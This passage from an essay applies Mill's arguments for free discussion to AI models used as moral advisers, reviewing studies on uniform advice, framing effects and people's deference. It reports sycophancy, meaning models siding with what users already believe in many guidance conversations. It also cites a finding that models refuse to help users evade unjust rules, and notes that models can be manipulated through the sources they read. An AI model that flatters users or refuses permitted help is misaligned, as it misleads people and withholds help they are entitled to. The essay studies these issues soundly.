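There have also been far fewer emancipations than there are patients in a medical study, and no two were alike. Scarce and ambiguous results make it harder to learn from a moral trial, but they strengthen the case for keeping some variety. Zollman's researchers are most likely to settle on the worse method when the two are almost equally good, so their mistake does little harm. In a moral dispute, one side may be far better, as abolition was, and the results may still be too few or too ambiguous to show it quickly, so a community that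 agrees too early can do great harm.

### Realists, constructivists and skeptics

How well the analogy holds depends on what one thinks makes a moral answer correct. A realist can treat a trial as evidence about moral facts that do not depend on it, but then needs a reason to think that people's reactions to living under a rule are a guide to those facts. That reason is easy to give for slavery, because the suffering of the enslaved is part of what made it wrong. It is harder to give when those who suffer cannot report their reactions. A society may, for example, reach a stable agreement about how to treat animals and still be badly wrong.

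The analogy suits a constructivist better. If right principles are those that people could agree to under fair conditions, an experiment in living comes close to testing what makes them right. But New Lanark is also a bigger problem for the constructivist, because the experimenter produced the agreement that was supposed to justify the experiment. Acceptance counts only if people could have withheld it, knew of other ways to live, and had not learned their standards from whoever ran the experiment.

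Someone who doubts that there is any moral truth can still investigate the facts on which people's moral views partly depended, such as whether freed people would work and whether violence would follow emancipation. She can also use other people's experiments to find out which ways of life she would enjoy. But she can call abolition an improvement only by standards that she and others happen to hold, so dissenters can lead her community to more accurate predictions and more satisfying lives, but not to moral truth.

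### Wrongs that nobody has noticed

Realists have another reason to keep moral inquiry open. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that our own society is probably committing some enormous wrong without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious wrongdoing, on the scale of death or slavery, that has very many victims and for which many people share responsibility.

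Like Bentham's Bulldog, Williams bases his historical argument on the record of past error. The Romans prided themselves on having given up human sacrifice while they crucified people and kept slaves. Williams thinks the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, but his own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted.

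A second argument does not depend on history. Suppose that there are fifteen practices, such as abortion, mass imprisonment and the neglect of the world's poor, and that we are 95 percent sure of each that it is not a catastrophe. If the fifteen judgments are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

$$0.95^{15}\approx 0.46,$$

so it is more likely than not that at least one is wrong.

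Williams thinks this understates the danger. The true list is surely longer, and some of the possible wrongs exclude one another. We might be punishing criminals much too harshly or much too leniently, but not both. If no two of the fifteen could occur together, the chance of a catastrophe would be 75 percent. Shared causes, however, would lower the chance. If all fifteen judgments came from one way of thinking and were right or wrong together, it would be only 5 percent, though a society that was wrong would then be guilty of fifteen catastrophes at once. Even 5 percent is a lot when the possible wrong is comparable to slavery. The result also depends heavily on the starting figure, since with 99 percent confidence in each judgment the independent calculation gives 14 percent.

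We cannot protect ourselves only by avoiding anything that might be wrong. A country that refuses to fight foreign wars may be failing people it could have rescued from a tyrant, and nobody can take precautions against a wrong that no one has thought of. Williams therefore recommends measures that would help whatever the catastrophe is. A society should try to discover its mistakes sooner by making it easier for people to develop, test and spread new moral and factual ideas. He thinks this is worth sacrifices like those people make in wartime, but admits that extreme measures might themselves be wrong.

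This argument supports inquiry in general, and it supports dissenters only so far as they help inquiry. On Williams's figures, a community with a protest movement against each of the fifteen practices should expect fewer than one of the movements to be right. It would have to put up with a great deal of mistaken moral criticism to find the criticism that mattered. But listening to fifteen movements demands much less of a community than obeying them, and it can look into a movement's claims without believing them.

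A society gains little from discovering a wrong if it cannot stop committing it. In 1861 the US Congress passed a constitutional amendment that would have barred the federal government from ever abolishing slavery and blocked later amendments on the subject. The states did not ratify it. Williams argues that even supporters of slavery should have opposed the amendment, because they might have been mistaken. He would like more laws to expire automatically unless people who have lived under them vote to keep them.

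## 2023 to 2026: How people use AI for moral advice and how far they follow it

How quickly a society notices its own wrongs depends partly on the answers people get to their moral questions, and many people now ask an AI system. Like the idealized single adviser, real assistants clearly have a large audience. Their advice is uniform in some ways and erratic in others, and people shift their views toward it but don't simply adopt it.

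### How many people ask

ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). This figure may be too high because, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out, one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had six times as many monthly visits as the next largest AI app, and that people spent four times as long on it as on all other AI apps combined, which would be about 80 percent of the total time. These are OpenAI's own claims about its lead, and much of the time spent on ChatGPT presumably goes on homework, office work and programming.

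Moral questions are a small share of what people ask AI. Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000, each from a different user. In roughly 38,000 of them, or 6 percent, people asked what they should do in their own lives. The most common subjects of these requests were health (27 percent), careers (26 percent), relationships (12 percent) and personal finance (11 percent), according to the University of Michigan. Ethics, which Anthropic counted as a separate subject, was not in the top four, so it accounted for at most 11 percent of these requests, or less than 0.7 percent of all the conversations.

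That figure leaves out many moral questions. Someone who asks whether to leave a sick husband or report a dishonest colleague is asking a moral question, even if a classifier labels it as relationships or careers. If ChatGPT's users resemble Claude's and have one conversation a week each, about 70 million people a week ask ChatGPT for personal guidance, and up to 8 million ask something the classifier would label as ethics. Both assumptions are crude, but even a tenth of these numbers would be a large audience for one adviser.

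An AI adviser can have many users without supplying a large share of the moral advice a community receives. A woman who asks ChatGPT about a quarrel with her brother may also ask her mother, and user counts do not measure whose advice she follows.

### The same few answers

Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked leading models ten times for a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The models gave only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know at least 200. When asked 100 times for a text about a famous physicist, the models named about 6 percent of the physicists on the relevant Wikipedia page and chose Einstein most often. Asking for several answers at once, or for alternatives, produced more variety but still left out many possible answers.

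A million students who ask separately all learn the same good proof. A test of accuracy would not detect this uniformity, because all the proofs are valid. Kirsten and colleagues did not test moral questions, and they note that what counts as a valid answer to a question about values may depend on one's values.

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models on 1,618 real moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they are in the wrong. In one, a parent of two can afford to pay for a brother's graduate school but would rather not. The researchers had a language model rewrite the posts so that the models being tested would be less likely to recognize them. They then asked the ten models for a verdict on each dilemma as many times as there were human verdicts, about 32 on average.

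When nearly all the people agreed, the models usually agreed with them. But when people were almost evenly divided, the rate at which GPT models approved of the action differed from the human rate by an average of 34 percentage points. So if people split 50–50 on a dilemma, a typical model would give one of the two verdicts about 84 percent of the time. Two users with that dilemma would hear the same verdict about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if they each asked a random member of the forum.

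The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Russo and colleagues sorted the reasons into 60 values, such as honesty and justice. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of their mentions, while people's top ten made up 35.2 percent. Nine values were on both lists, but the models relied much more heavily on a few familiar ones, above all autonomy, which made up 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of people's. People raised child welfare and communication, among other values, more often than the models did.

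This comparison is between one model and about thirty people. A single person would probably also appeal to a narrow range of values, so the result doesn't show that a model gives worse advice than a friend would. The result still matters because one model can replace many different friends. Russo and colleagues widened the models' range by drawing sets of values from the reasons people give on each topic and telling the models to reason from them. This improved the match with human verdicts by 64.3 percent and increased the variety of values by 13.1 percent. A developer could do the same, but it would be deliberately giving people different answers to the same question.

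### Models that disagree with one another and with themselves

People who use different assistants may get different answers. Sachdeva and van Nuenen found in 2025 that models seldom agreed on everyday dilemmas, according to van Nuenen's *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026). For the newer paper, van Nuenen had four inexpensive models from different companies sort 11,565 posts from a Reddit forum about relationships into 70 kinds of problem. All four chose the same kind for only 17.8 percent of the posts. In one post, a young woman with severe anxiety about large groups wrote that her boyfriend insisted on spending every weekend with his family. One model classified this as a violation of her boundaries, while the others classified it as a family conflict or an imbalance of effort.

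The models' advice was much more alike than their diagnoses. The forum's most popular comments contained about five times as much language urging or permitting action as offering sympathy, whereas the models offered about four times as much sympathy as permission to act. On 153 posts, at least 70 percent of the comments leaned toward leaving the partner, often because of abuse or infidelity. The models recommended leaving about half as often as people did.

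The forum's voting system rewards blunt advice, so its users are not a good standard of judgment, and van Nuenen does not treat them as one. A cautious answer may also be wiser when the adviser has heard only one side. But models from four companies all differed from the forum's advice in the same direction. Someone who switched from one model to another might see her problem described differently but get much the same encouragement to reflect and communicate.

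A single model can also contradict itself. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) told three small models to reason from one ethical theory at a time, such as utilitarianism, which judges actions by their results. They gave the models three versions of each scenario, translated the answers into formal logic and checked them for contradictions. The contradiction rate ranged from almost zero to 78 percent, depending on the theory and the scenario. Some of the contradictions may be reasonable, since the versions raised slightly different moral considerations. Larger models might also do better.

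Larger models' advice can also change with how the reasons are presented. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Google DeepMind, tested four leading models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in 48,000 simulated conversations about 200 dilemmas. The simulated user described a dilemma, gave a reason for acting and a reason against, and asked what to do. Reversing the order of the two reasons reversed the recommendation in 13 to 22 percent of cases, depending on the model. Giving the reasons in separate messages instead of together reversed it in 10 to 24 percent, and the later reason then tended to count for more. Irrelevant remarks, such as talk about the weather, had no effect.

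This makes advice less uniform, but it protects a community only a little. Suppose the way people tell their story reverses a model's usual verdict for one user in five. When the usual verdict is wrong, four users in five still get the same wrong answer. The fifth gets the right answer and may object, so the community isn't unanimously wrong. But when the usual verdict is right, one user in five gets bad advice.

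### Siding with the person who asks

Tennant and colleagues also had some simulated users say at the start which option they favored. Three of the four models then moved toward that option, by 2 to 6.5 percent of the rating scale on average and by up to 75 percent in individual cases. The fourth model, Claude Opus 4.6, showed no significant shift. Models that moved further also used more language that seemed intended to justify the user's choice. So a user who checks advice by asking for reasons may get reasons chosen to fit what she already thinks.

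The same fault, which researchers call sycophancy, also occurs in real conversations. Anthropic's study, as quoted by Willison (2026), found it in 9 percent of conversations in which people sought guidance from Claude. The rate was 25 percent in conversations about relationships and 38 percent in those about spirituality. Many people already have strong feelings about these subjects, and a model has few facts with which to contradict them.

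An adviser that sides with everyone cannot lead a community to one opinion. A butcher and a vegetarian could each ask it about eating meat and leave reassured. The community would stay just as divided, but neither person would have heard a serious objection, and each might now have better arguments for an unexamined view.

### What it takes to change someone's mind

In 2023 Krügel and colleagues showed people ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save several others. The advice was inconsistent but still shifted people's judgments, and Nokhiz and colleagues report that the participants underestimated its influence on them. However, few people face such a choice, and the participants read prepared text instead of talking to ChatGPT.

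*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies that used everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds it would fetch $300 online. In the first study, 189 people in the United Kingdom considered six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice written by the AI model GPT-4o. Some participants read advice to choose the selfish option, and others the altruistic one. The researchers told some that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from Frederick Shields, a man with a doctorate in philosophy. Participants then marked their own answer on a scale from −50 (selfish) to 50 (altruistic).

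Participants who read selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than those who read altruistic advice. Whether the advice was attributed to a philosopher or to ChatGPT made no significant difference to this effect, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable (57.6 out of 100, against 51.1 for ChatGPT). They also found him more trustworthy when the advice was altruistic. Surveys that ask people whether they trust AI on moral questions may therefore be a poor guide to how much it influences them.

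In the second study, 490 people answered a dilemma and then tried a system called AdviceAI, which the researchers had instructed to give some of them useless advice. It recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants to one participant who asked about teammates not doing their share. Participants given useless advice rated it at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, while those who used a helpful version rated its advice at 38. Everyone then read a piece of advice from the first study, which they thought AdviceAI had just written, and answered the original dilemma again.

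Their answers moved by 18.5 points on average, and those who had seen the useless version moved about as much as the rest. This figure overstates the influence of advice because it counts movement in either direction, and the study had no comparison group that answered twice without advice. The researchers had also picked two dilemmas on which the advice had worked well in the first study. The net changes are more informative. Among people who had used the helpful version, selfish advice made the average answer about 18 points more selfish, and altruistic advice made it about 6 points more altruistic.

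The third study tested whether people ignore an adviser's record because they judge its arguments on their merits. All 663 participants used the helpful version and then received selfish advice. Some got the original reasons, and some got only a recommendation and a restatement of the dilemma. Others got absurd reasons, for instance that a laptop might become sentient and feel underappreciated if its owner sold it too cheaply. The recommendation without reasons worked about as well as the one with the original reasons, and across those two groups the average answer fell from 25.3 to 16.9. The absurd reasons had the opposite effect, making answers about 7 points more altruistic. In a separate 2026 study, Krügel and colleagues also found that adding a justification did not make advice more persuasive.

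Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to the recommendation itself. This check protects people from nonsensical advice, but hardly at all from advice that is plausible and wrong. Hazlett accepted that voters may defer to an adviser if they can tell when to take the advice. Landes and colleagues' participants could tell when advice was ridiculous, which is much easier than telling when to take it.

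The participants did not follow the advice very far, though. In the third study, a person who started at the average of 25.3 and adopted the advice completely would have ended at −50. The average answer moved only about 11 percent of that distance and remained on the altruistic side. In the jury model with an opinion leader, a group whose members follow a better judge about one time in ten is roughly as accurate as a group whose members never do. That rate is not directly comparable to the 11 percent shift, because a small shift changes a decision only for someone who was nearly undecided. The participants also had nothing at stake, and most disagreed with the advice at first. People who ask an assistant because they are unsure might follow it much further.

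Some evidence favors the adviser. Landes and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues in which people rated a model's moral advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than an expert's. They also cite a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, and the effect had not changed significantly two months later. High ratings do not prove that advice is right, as the bare recommendations show. But the conspiracy study suggests that an AI system can correct false beliefs as well as create them, and that the correction can last.

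### What developers say they want

Anthropic tests for sycophancy by checking whether a model is willing to push back, keep to a position when a user challenges it, praise ideas only as much as they deserve, and speak frankly whatever the user wants to hear. The researchers from Google DeepMind similarly think a model should offer the best arguments available, not ones that support a conclusion the user prefers, and that its verdict should not depend on how the user presents the case. Kirsten and colleagues report that OpenAI and Meta have also put more emphasis on balanced answers.

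These are good standards for a single conversation, but applied to millions, they would bring real systems closer to the single adviser. A model that met DeepMind's standard perfectly would give everyone who described the same dilemma the same verdict, whatever order they told it in and whatever they hoped to hear. Each user would get more honest advice, but the community would lose these two sources of variety. Balance would help if it meant presenting several views with their strongest arguments, but less if everyone got the same summary of the same two views and the same recommendation.

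### Effects on a whole population

Most of these experiments measure how far people's answers move on average. A community's variety of opinion depends on the spread of its members' views, which can grow or shrink whichever way the average moves. In Landes and colleagues' third study, participants given good reasons or no reasons all got the same recommendation for their dilemma, yet their answers became slightly more spread out, with the standard deviation rising from 31.5 to 34.8. This is probably because the advice opposed what most of them thought, so it persuaded some of them but not others.

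Uniform advice can therefore create dissent when it contradicts the majority. But if models usually share the majority's view when people largely agree, as Russo and colleagues found, uniform advice would more often reinforce that view. The relationship forum was an exception, because the models were most reluctant to recommend leaving where commenters most agreed on it.

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) measured the spread of opinion directly. They compared conversations with AI to deliberative polls, in which randomly sampled citizens give their opinions before and after reading balanced briefings, discussing policies in small groups and questioning experts. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each one of six models and one of twelve topics, such as tax reform or rules for chatbots. Three quarters discussed the topic with the model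 for about ten minutes, and the rest talked to it about travel.

People who discussed the topic changed their opinions by an average of 0.94 points on a 0-to-10 scale for questions about American politics and 1.30 points for questions about AI. Their opinions tended to move in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals, while the opinions of people who talked about travel did not. If deliberative polls change minds for good reasons, this is encouraging evidence about AI's influence. But as Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, a model could still move people in the right direction with faulty arguments.

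The polls had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, by 0.31 points on average, while the AI conversations left the gap almost unchanged. The overall spread of opinion grew a little, though not significantly more than among the people who talked about travel. Kroner Dale and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain why the AI conversations did not reduce polarization, but they are not sure. They also found that the six models influenced people in much the same way, which they consider good news, but this weakens the hope that competition between assistants will keep a community's opinions varied.

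So today's assistants reach as many people as a single shared adviser would, but this experiment does not show that they lead those people to the same opinion. It tested policy proposals, not personal moral choices, and each participant had one ten-minute conversation and did not discuss it with the others. Outside an experiment, people return to the same assistant for years and talk to friends who have asked it the same questions. A community could slowly come to agree in this way, and a study like this one would not detect it.

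## Mill's argument applied to an adviser that silences no one

Suppose a community slowly comes to agree because its members consult the same AI system. Nobody has stopped anyone from speaking, and each person who followed the advice was free to ignore it. The parts of Mill's argument that don't depend on censorship still apply, but the adviser complicates them because it can both reduce and supply opposition to an opinion.

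### Who assumes infallibility

In Mill's sense, people assume infallibility when they decide a question for others. A woman who follows an AI system's advice about her own life decides only for herself, so she does not assume infallibility. She may even be unusually modest about her own judgment. Mill observes in *On Liberty* that the less people trust their own judgment, the more they rely on "the world," by which they mean their own party, sect or class. A system trained on the writings of many countries is a better authority than any of these, so a modest person has more reason to trust it and may forget that it can be wrong too.

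The adviser can state its doubts openly, but this does not keep its users from all doing the same thing. Suppose it tells everyone who conceived a child with donated sperm that it is 70 percent sure they should tell the child about the donor early. Parents who trust this figure will all do so, and none of them will try the alternative, although it has a 30 percent chance of being better.

It is also doubtful that an AI system can claim anything, including infallibility. In *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Étienne Brown (2026) reports an argument by Butlin and Viebahn that a speaker can make assertions only if others can sanction it. We can stop trusting a language model that misleads us, as we would a broken thermometer, but losing our trust is not bad for it. If they are right, the adviser does not assume its own infallibility, though users could still treat its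 answers as final.

The developer comes closest to being a censor. Brown argues that a social media company needs a justification for making a post very hard to find, just as it would for deleting it, because the speaker loses the audience either way. Similar reasoning applies to a company whose model never mentions some moral view. Its users could look elsewhere, but people who have never heard of a view do not know to look for it. Such a company would be deciding the question for others in nearly Mill's sense, unlike a company whose model reported every view and then recommended one.

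### Whether anyone can correct the adviser

Mill's premise about correction still applies even if nobody assumes infallibility. An AI system may have met more objections in training than any human has, but that does not show that it changes its answer when it meets a good one.

Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) used *MILLSTONE*, a test inspired by *On Liberty*, to ask language models about 107 American controversies, from drone strikes to school uniforms. The models had to pick a side, first without any arguments and then after reading arguments written by people. Sometimes all the arguments favored one side, sometimes three out of four did, and sometimes they were evenly split. Five models answered all the questions, and four others answered only the ten on which the first five disagreed most.

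The answers usually moved toward the arguments. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, was evenly split on taking down historic statues. After reading only arguments for removal it favored removal every time, and after reading only arguments against, it opposed removal 97 percent of the time. Triedman and Shmatikov scored each model's openness on an issue as

$$\frac{100}{9}\sum_c w_c\,|p_c-p_0|.$$

Here $p_0$ is the share of answers in favor before the model reads any arguments, and $p_c$ is the share after it reads set $c$. The sum includes only sets that reverse the model's usual answer. The weight $w_c$ is 1 for one-sided sets, 2 for three-to-one sets and 3 for balanced ones. A model that started wholly in favor, and turned wholly against whenever most of the arguments were against, would score 33. The highest average among the five models was 7.1, so on many issues the arguments did not change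 a model's side. A higher score is not always better, because reversals after balanced arguments get the most weight, even though such arguments give little reason to change sides.

Triedman and Shmatikov point out that a model open to argument is also open to manipulation, because anyone who controls the sources it reads can influence its answers. An honest dissenter has the opposite problem, because persuading the model usually changes its answer only in her own conversation. A teacher who loses an argument may teach something different the next day, but a model changes for everyone only if its developer retrains it or the argument gets into the sources it consults. A user who has won an argument with the model may not realize that other users still get the old answer.

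### Half-truths, stated and unstated

Mill's Anglican in London could now ask an AI adviser what a Confucian would say about his duties to his father and get a decent answer in seconds. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and have no stable standpoint of their own. Mill thought few people can judge fairly between two sides when only one has an advocate. An AI adviser could supply the missing advocate on almost any question that people have already debated.

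But a fair report can make a view less forceful. A balanced summary of eighteenth-century opinion would have given Rousseau one sentence, saying that some critics see drawbacks in civilization. Readers would have known his position without feeling the shock that, on Mill's account, made them reconsider their own. Mill says that truth has a chance only if each side is "so advocated as to be listened to."

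Models may also offer less variety to users who do not ask for it. On 26 of the 107 issues, the five models that answered every question gave nearly the same answers, and on 21 of these they were almost unanimous. They agreed every time that AI is beneficial for society. On 12 issues, at least two models differed by more than 80 percentage points, so someone who consulted all five would meet sharp disagreement on about one issue in nine.

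An adviser cannot report a view that nobody has put into words. Many half-truths begin with people who know from experience that something is wrong before they can say what. In 1835, an adviser that had read every publication on apprenticeship in Jamaica would have learned very little from the apprentices, who had not yet testified. If its answers had satisfied most people in Britain, fewer might have thought an inquiry necessary.

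Perhaps an AI system could form the new view itself. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, note that professional Go players improved after they saw how AI programs play, and suggest that AI advisers might likewise offer new ways of thinking morally. This could be their greatest benefit. But a Go player can test a strange move by seeing whether it wins, while testing a strange moral idea usually requires people to live by it for a while. An adviser that thought its own idea was probably false would not normally recommend doing so.

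### Right answers without understanding

Suppose a father asks whether he may read his teenage daughter's diary, and the adviser answers, correctly, that he should not. If he accepts the answer without knowing why it is right, he relies on what philosophers call pure moral testimony. Alison Hills argued in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), and again in *Moral Testimony* (2013), that a person can gain moral knowledge this way but not moral understanding.

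For Hills, understanding why something is wrong consists of six abilities. The father would have to be able to follow someone else's explanation and give one in his own words. He would also have to be able to conclude that reading the diary is wrong when told that it would invade his daughter's privacy, and to supply that reason when told only that it is wrong. Finally, he would have to be able to make both inferences in similar cases, such as secretly tracking her phone. People acquire these abilities mainly by practice, much as they learn to ride a bicycle. Altepeter's *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* notes that Hills contrasts a person who is her own moral compass with one who merely has "access to a moral compass," which describes someone with a reliable AI adviser well.

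The father's belief is already close to a dead dogma. He cannot tell whether it applies to the phone, and he may give it up as soon as a friend argues that parents are entitled to know everything.

Some philosophers think Hills asks too much. Karen Jones describes Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognizing it, and who should take women's word for it when he cannot see what they see. Hills accepts that people whose judgment is biased or undeveloped may do best to trust someone better. Julia Markovits compares moral advice with a doctor's prescription, which a patient can have good reason to follow without knowing how the drug works. Hills would reply that the expertise is then the doctor's, not the patient's. A blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), grants that testimony yields knowledge at best, but denies that people would understand more if they disregarded it.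 That seems right, since a student who looks up the answer to a problem can still work out why it is correct, and may find this easier than solving the problem unaided. But many students stop once they have the answer, and in the experiments on everyday dilemmas, recommendations without reasons influenced people about as much as recommendations with them.

An adviser that gives reasons makes understanding possible. Hills has no objection to advice that people assess for themselves, and *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can be a source of understanding if it is cooperative rather than deferential. A father who hears the explanation can begin to apply it to other cases. But he may still lack first-hand experience, and *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that Hills's account leaves out its importance. A man whose own mother read his diary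 probably understands the wrong better than someone who has only had it explained to him.

Mill's standard is even higher, because a person could have all six of Hills's abilities without having heard the case for the other side. To meet it, the adviser would also have to give the father the best reasons *for* reading the diary, such as signs that his daughter may harm herself, and let him decide whether those reasons outweigh her privacy.

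This loss to the individual may also affect whether the community finds the truth. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai cite the philosopher Iskra Fileva, who argues that people owe it to their community to use their own moral judgment. Those who always defer leave the work of checking the authorities to everyone else.

A small calculation supports her. Take an adviser that is right on 90 percent of questions with two possible answers. Suppose its users understand enough to spot half of its mistakes, but also wrongly reject one in twenty of its correct answers. Each user is then right

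$$0.90\times 0.95+0.10\times 0.50=0.905,$$

or 90.5 percent of the time, which is hardly better than following the adviser blindly. But if people notice different mistakes, about half the community objects when the adviser is wrong, compared with one person in twenty when it is right. Widespread objection then warns everyone to look again. The users' understanding does little for their own accuracy but a great deal for the community's chance of noticing an error, so they have little selfish reason to acquire it.

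### An opponent on request

If no believer was left to argue the other side, Mill wanted a substitute as vivid as "a dissentient champion, eager for his conversion." *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CONSIDER, an attempt at such a substitute. It deals with disputes such as abortion and immigration, in which people's opinions are often part of their identity and the two sides have no obvious middle ground. It is meant to clarify what users value, not to bring them closer to their opponents.

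A user first narrows a topic to a concrete question, such as whether a particular act in a war was justified. An AI agent asks what she believes, why, and how strongly, and writes a summary for her to correct. A second agent uses the summary to write an opposing position, including which commitments are non-negotiable. A third argues that position with her and tries to find out whether they disagree about facts or about values. Other models then analyze the conversation and assess, among other things, how far she acknowledged uncertainty. Settling the opposing position in advance should keep the opponent from drifting toward the user's views or merely reversing what she says.

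Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER in February 2026, but nobody has yet measured whether it helps people understand their own views or anyone else's. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues warn that users might treat the exchange as a contest to win, or become more entrenched in their views. The opponents might also represent only a narrow range of moral outlooks, which would give users a false impression of having heard every side.

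A language model may argue either side of a question equally well, which gives it an advantage over a human devil's advocate. According to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), people assigned to argue against a group often struggle to defend what they do not believe, and their objections can be superficial. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai show that we can learn from speakers who do not mean what they say. In their example, a colleague always jokes that a biologist has messed up her statistics, and one day the joke makes her think back and discover a real mistake. But she would usually laugh it off, whereas she would check at once if a colleague trained in statistics raised the same question seriously. Someone who knows that her opponent will argue for anything can dismiss a good objection just as easily.

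A believer is also less likely to give in. This matters because people learn a good deal from how a committed advocate answers later objections, and she can't answer them if she gives in to the first. When Llama 3.1 405B read only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, it opposed the law every time. After Triedman and Shmatikov added a single argument in favor, it opposed the law only 6.7 percent of the time. They had asked for the model's answer without telling it to defend a side, so CONSIDER's opponent may hold out longer.

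Belief also gives people a reason to act without being asked. They raise their view at inconvenient moments, spend years looking for evidence, and show by example what living by it involves. An AI opponent can probably meet Mill's demand that people hear the other side in its most persuasive form. It does much less to meet his demand that someone contest the accepted opinion, because it usually argues only when asked, and people who feel sure of an opinion seldom ask.

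### A confidant for the dissenter

In a conformist town, a dissenter may have nobody to talk to. An AI system will discuss his doubts at any hour and can tell him that his view has a long history and serious defenders elsewhere. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues cite evidence that people fear judgment less when they talk to a chatbot, so Mill's timid thinkers could at least follow an argument to its end with one.

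Dissenters might still say nothing in public. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, divided 96 people into groups of four, each with three powerful "seniors" in the majority and one "junior" in the minority. In some discussions, an AI system regularly raised its own objections to the majority's view, which improved the atmosphere and left participants more satisfied. In others, the junior could also send the system private messages, which it rephrased and posted as if they were its own ideas. Juniors then took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. Lee and colleagues warn that relaying messages this way may obscure human dissent or lead people to discount it.

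In an earlier study, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior who had heard an AI devil's advocate said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Others doubted that it was worth the effort if the decision stayed the same. In both studies the AI system helped by disagreeing with the majority in front of everyone, which a private confidant cannot do. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues describe a risk they call displacement, in which people come to prefer arguing with an AI system to arguing with one another. Their neighbors would then never hear their doubts.

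Dissent becomes harder if the adviser takes the majority's side. The dissenter's neighbors could once appeal only to custom, but now they can say that an impartial expert agrees with them and that he could have asked it himself. They may conclude that he is stubborn or careless rather than merely odd. Even a sympathetic adviser may not help him act on his view, since *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help users evade unjust rules. A shared adviser does make dissent easier where it disagrees with the majority, but models usually share near-unanimous opinions, so the dissenters who most need support are the least likely to get it.

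### Compared with the debate we have

It is fairer to compare the adviser with public debate as it now exists, which is most people's alternative, than with Socrates. Much of that debate takes place on social media. Brown cites a finding by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that 1 percent of the authors on Twitter (now X) received 80 percent of the views. Companies design their feeds to hold people's attention, which often means promoting the most sensational version of an opinion. Many people avoid moral arguments altogether because they might lose friends. Mill estimated that ninety-nine out of a hundred educated people had never properly considered the other side's case.

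An adviser could put that case to each of them in its best form, in language they understand and without contempt. It could answer their questions for as long as they liked, and it would not call them wicked for disagreeing. If the aim is for ordinary people to know the grounds for their opinions and the reasons against them, such an adviser might achieve more than public debate ever has. Anyone who values free discussion for its results, as Mill did, should welcome it.

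But this argument supports an adviser that people use as a teacher or an opponent, and people who are busy or worried often just want to know what to do. The same system can play all these roles, and its effect on the community depends largely on which one its users choose. They will get the benefits Mill describes only if they regularly use it as a teacher or an opponent, which demands more of them.

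The adviser also depends on the debate it would replace. It can explain the case for and against abolishing prisons because people have spent decades making both cases. If people leave such disputes to the adviser, later versions will have less to learn from, and the arguments they repeat will fit new circumstances less and less well. An adviser is probably better than social media at spreading existing arguments, but people who disagree in public are still better placed to produce new ones and to notice when the adviser is wrong. A community can have both the adviser and public debate if enough people continue the debate once they no longer need it to decide what to do.

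### Which steps survive without a censor

Two steps of Mill's argument apply in full to an adviser that silences no one. One is his premise about correction, which applies to a good adviser as much as it did to Marcus Aurelius. The other is his warning that people forget the grounds for an opinion no one contests.

Mill's argument from partial truth partly applies, because an adviser can spread neglected views only if someone has already stated them. His demand that arguments come from people who believe them also partly applies, since a model can supply strong arguments without believing them but doesn't supply a believer's persistence or example. His complaint about social pressure applies wherever the adviser adds its authority to the majority's view, but is much weaker where the adviser supports the dissenter.

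The charge of assuming infallibility does not apply if the developer hides nothing and people remain free to look elsewhere. Neither does Mill's history of persecution, since nobody is using force. But Mill's simplest remedy, repealing the laws that punish heretics, is also unavailable, because a community that freely agrees with a good adviser has no such law to repeal. It would instead have to find people willing to disagree and decide which questions most need them.

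## Kitcher's and Zollman's models applied to one adviser that everyone consults

Kitcher's ten chemists do worst when they all use the same method, and a truthful adviser can easily lead them to do so. Suppose each chemist asks the adviser which method is more promising. It correctly answers method I, so all ten use that method, although they would be more likely to find the molecule's structure if four of them used method II.

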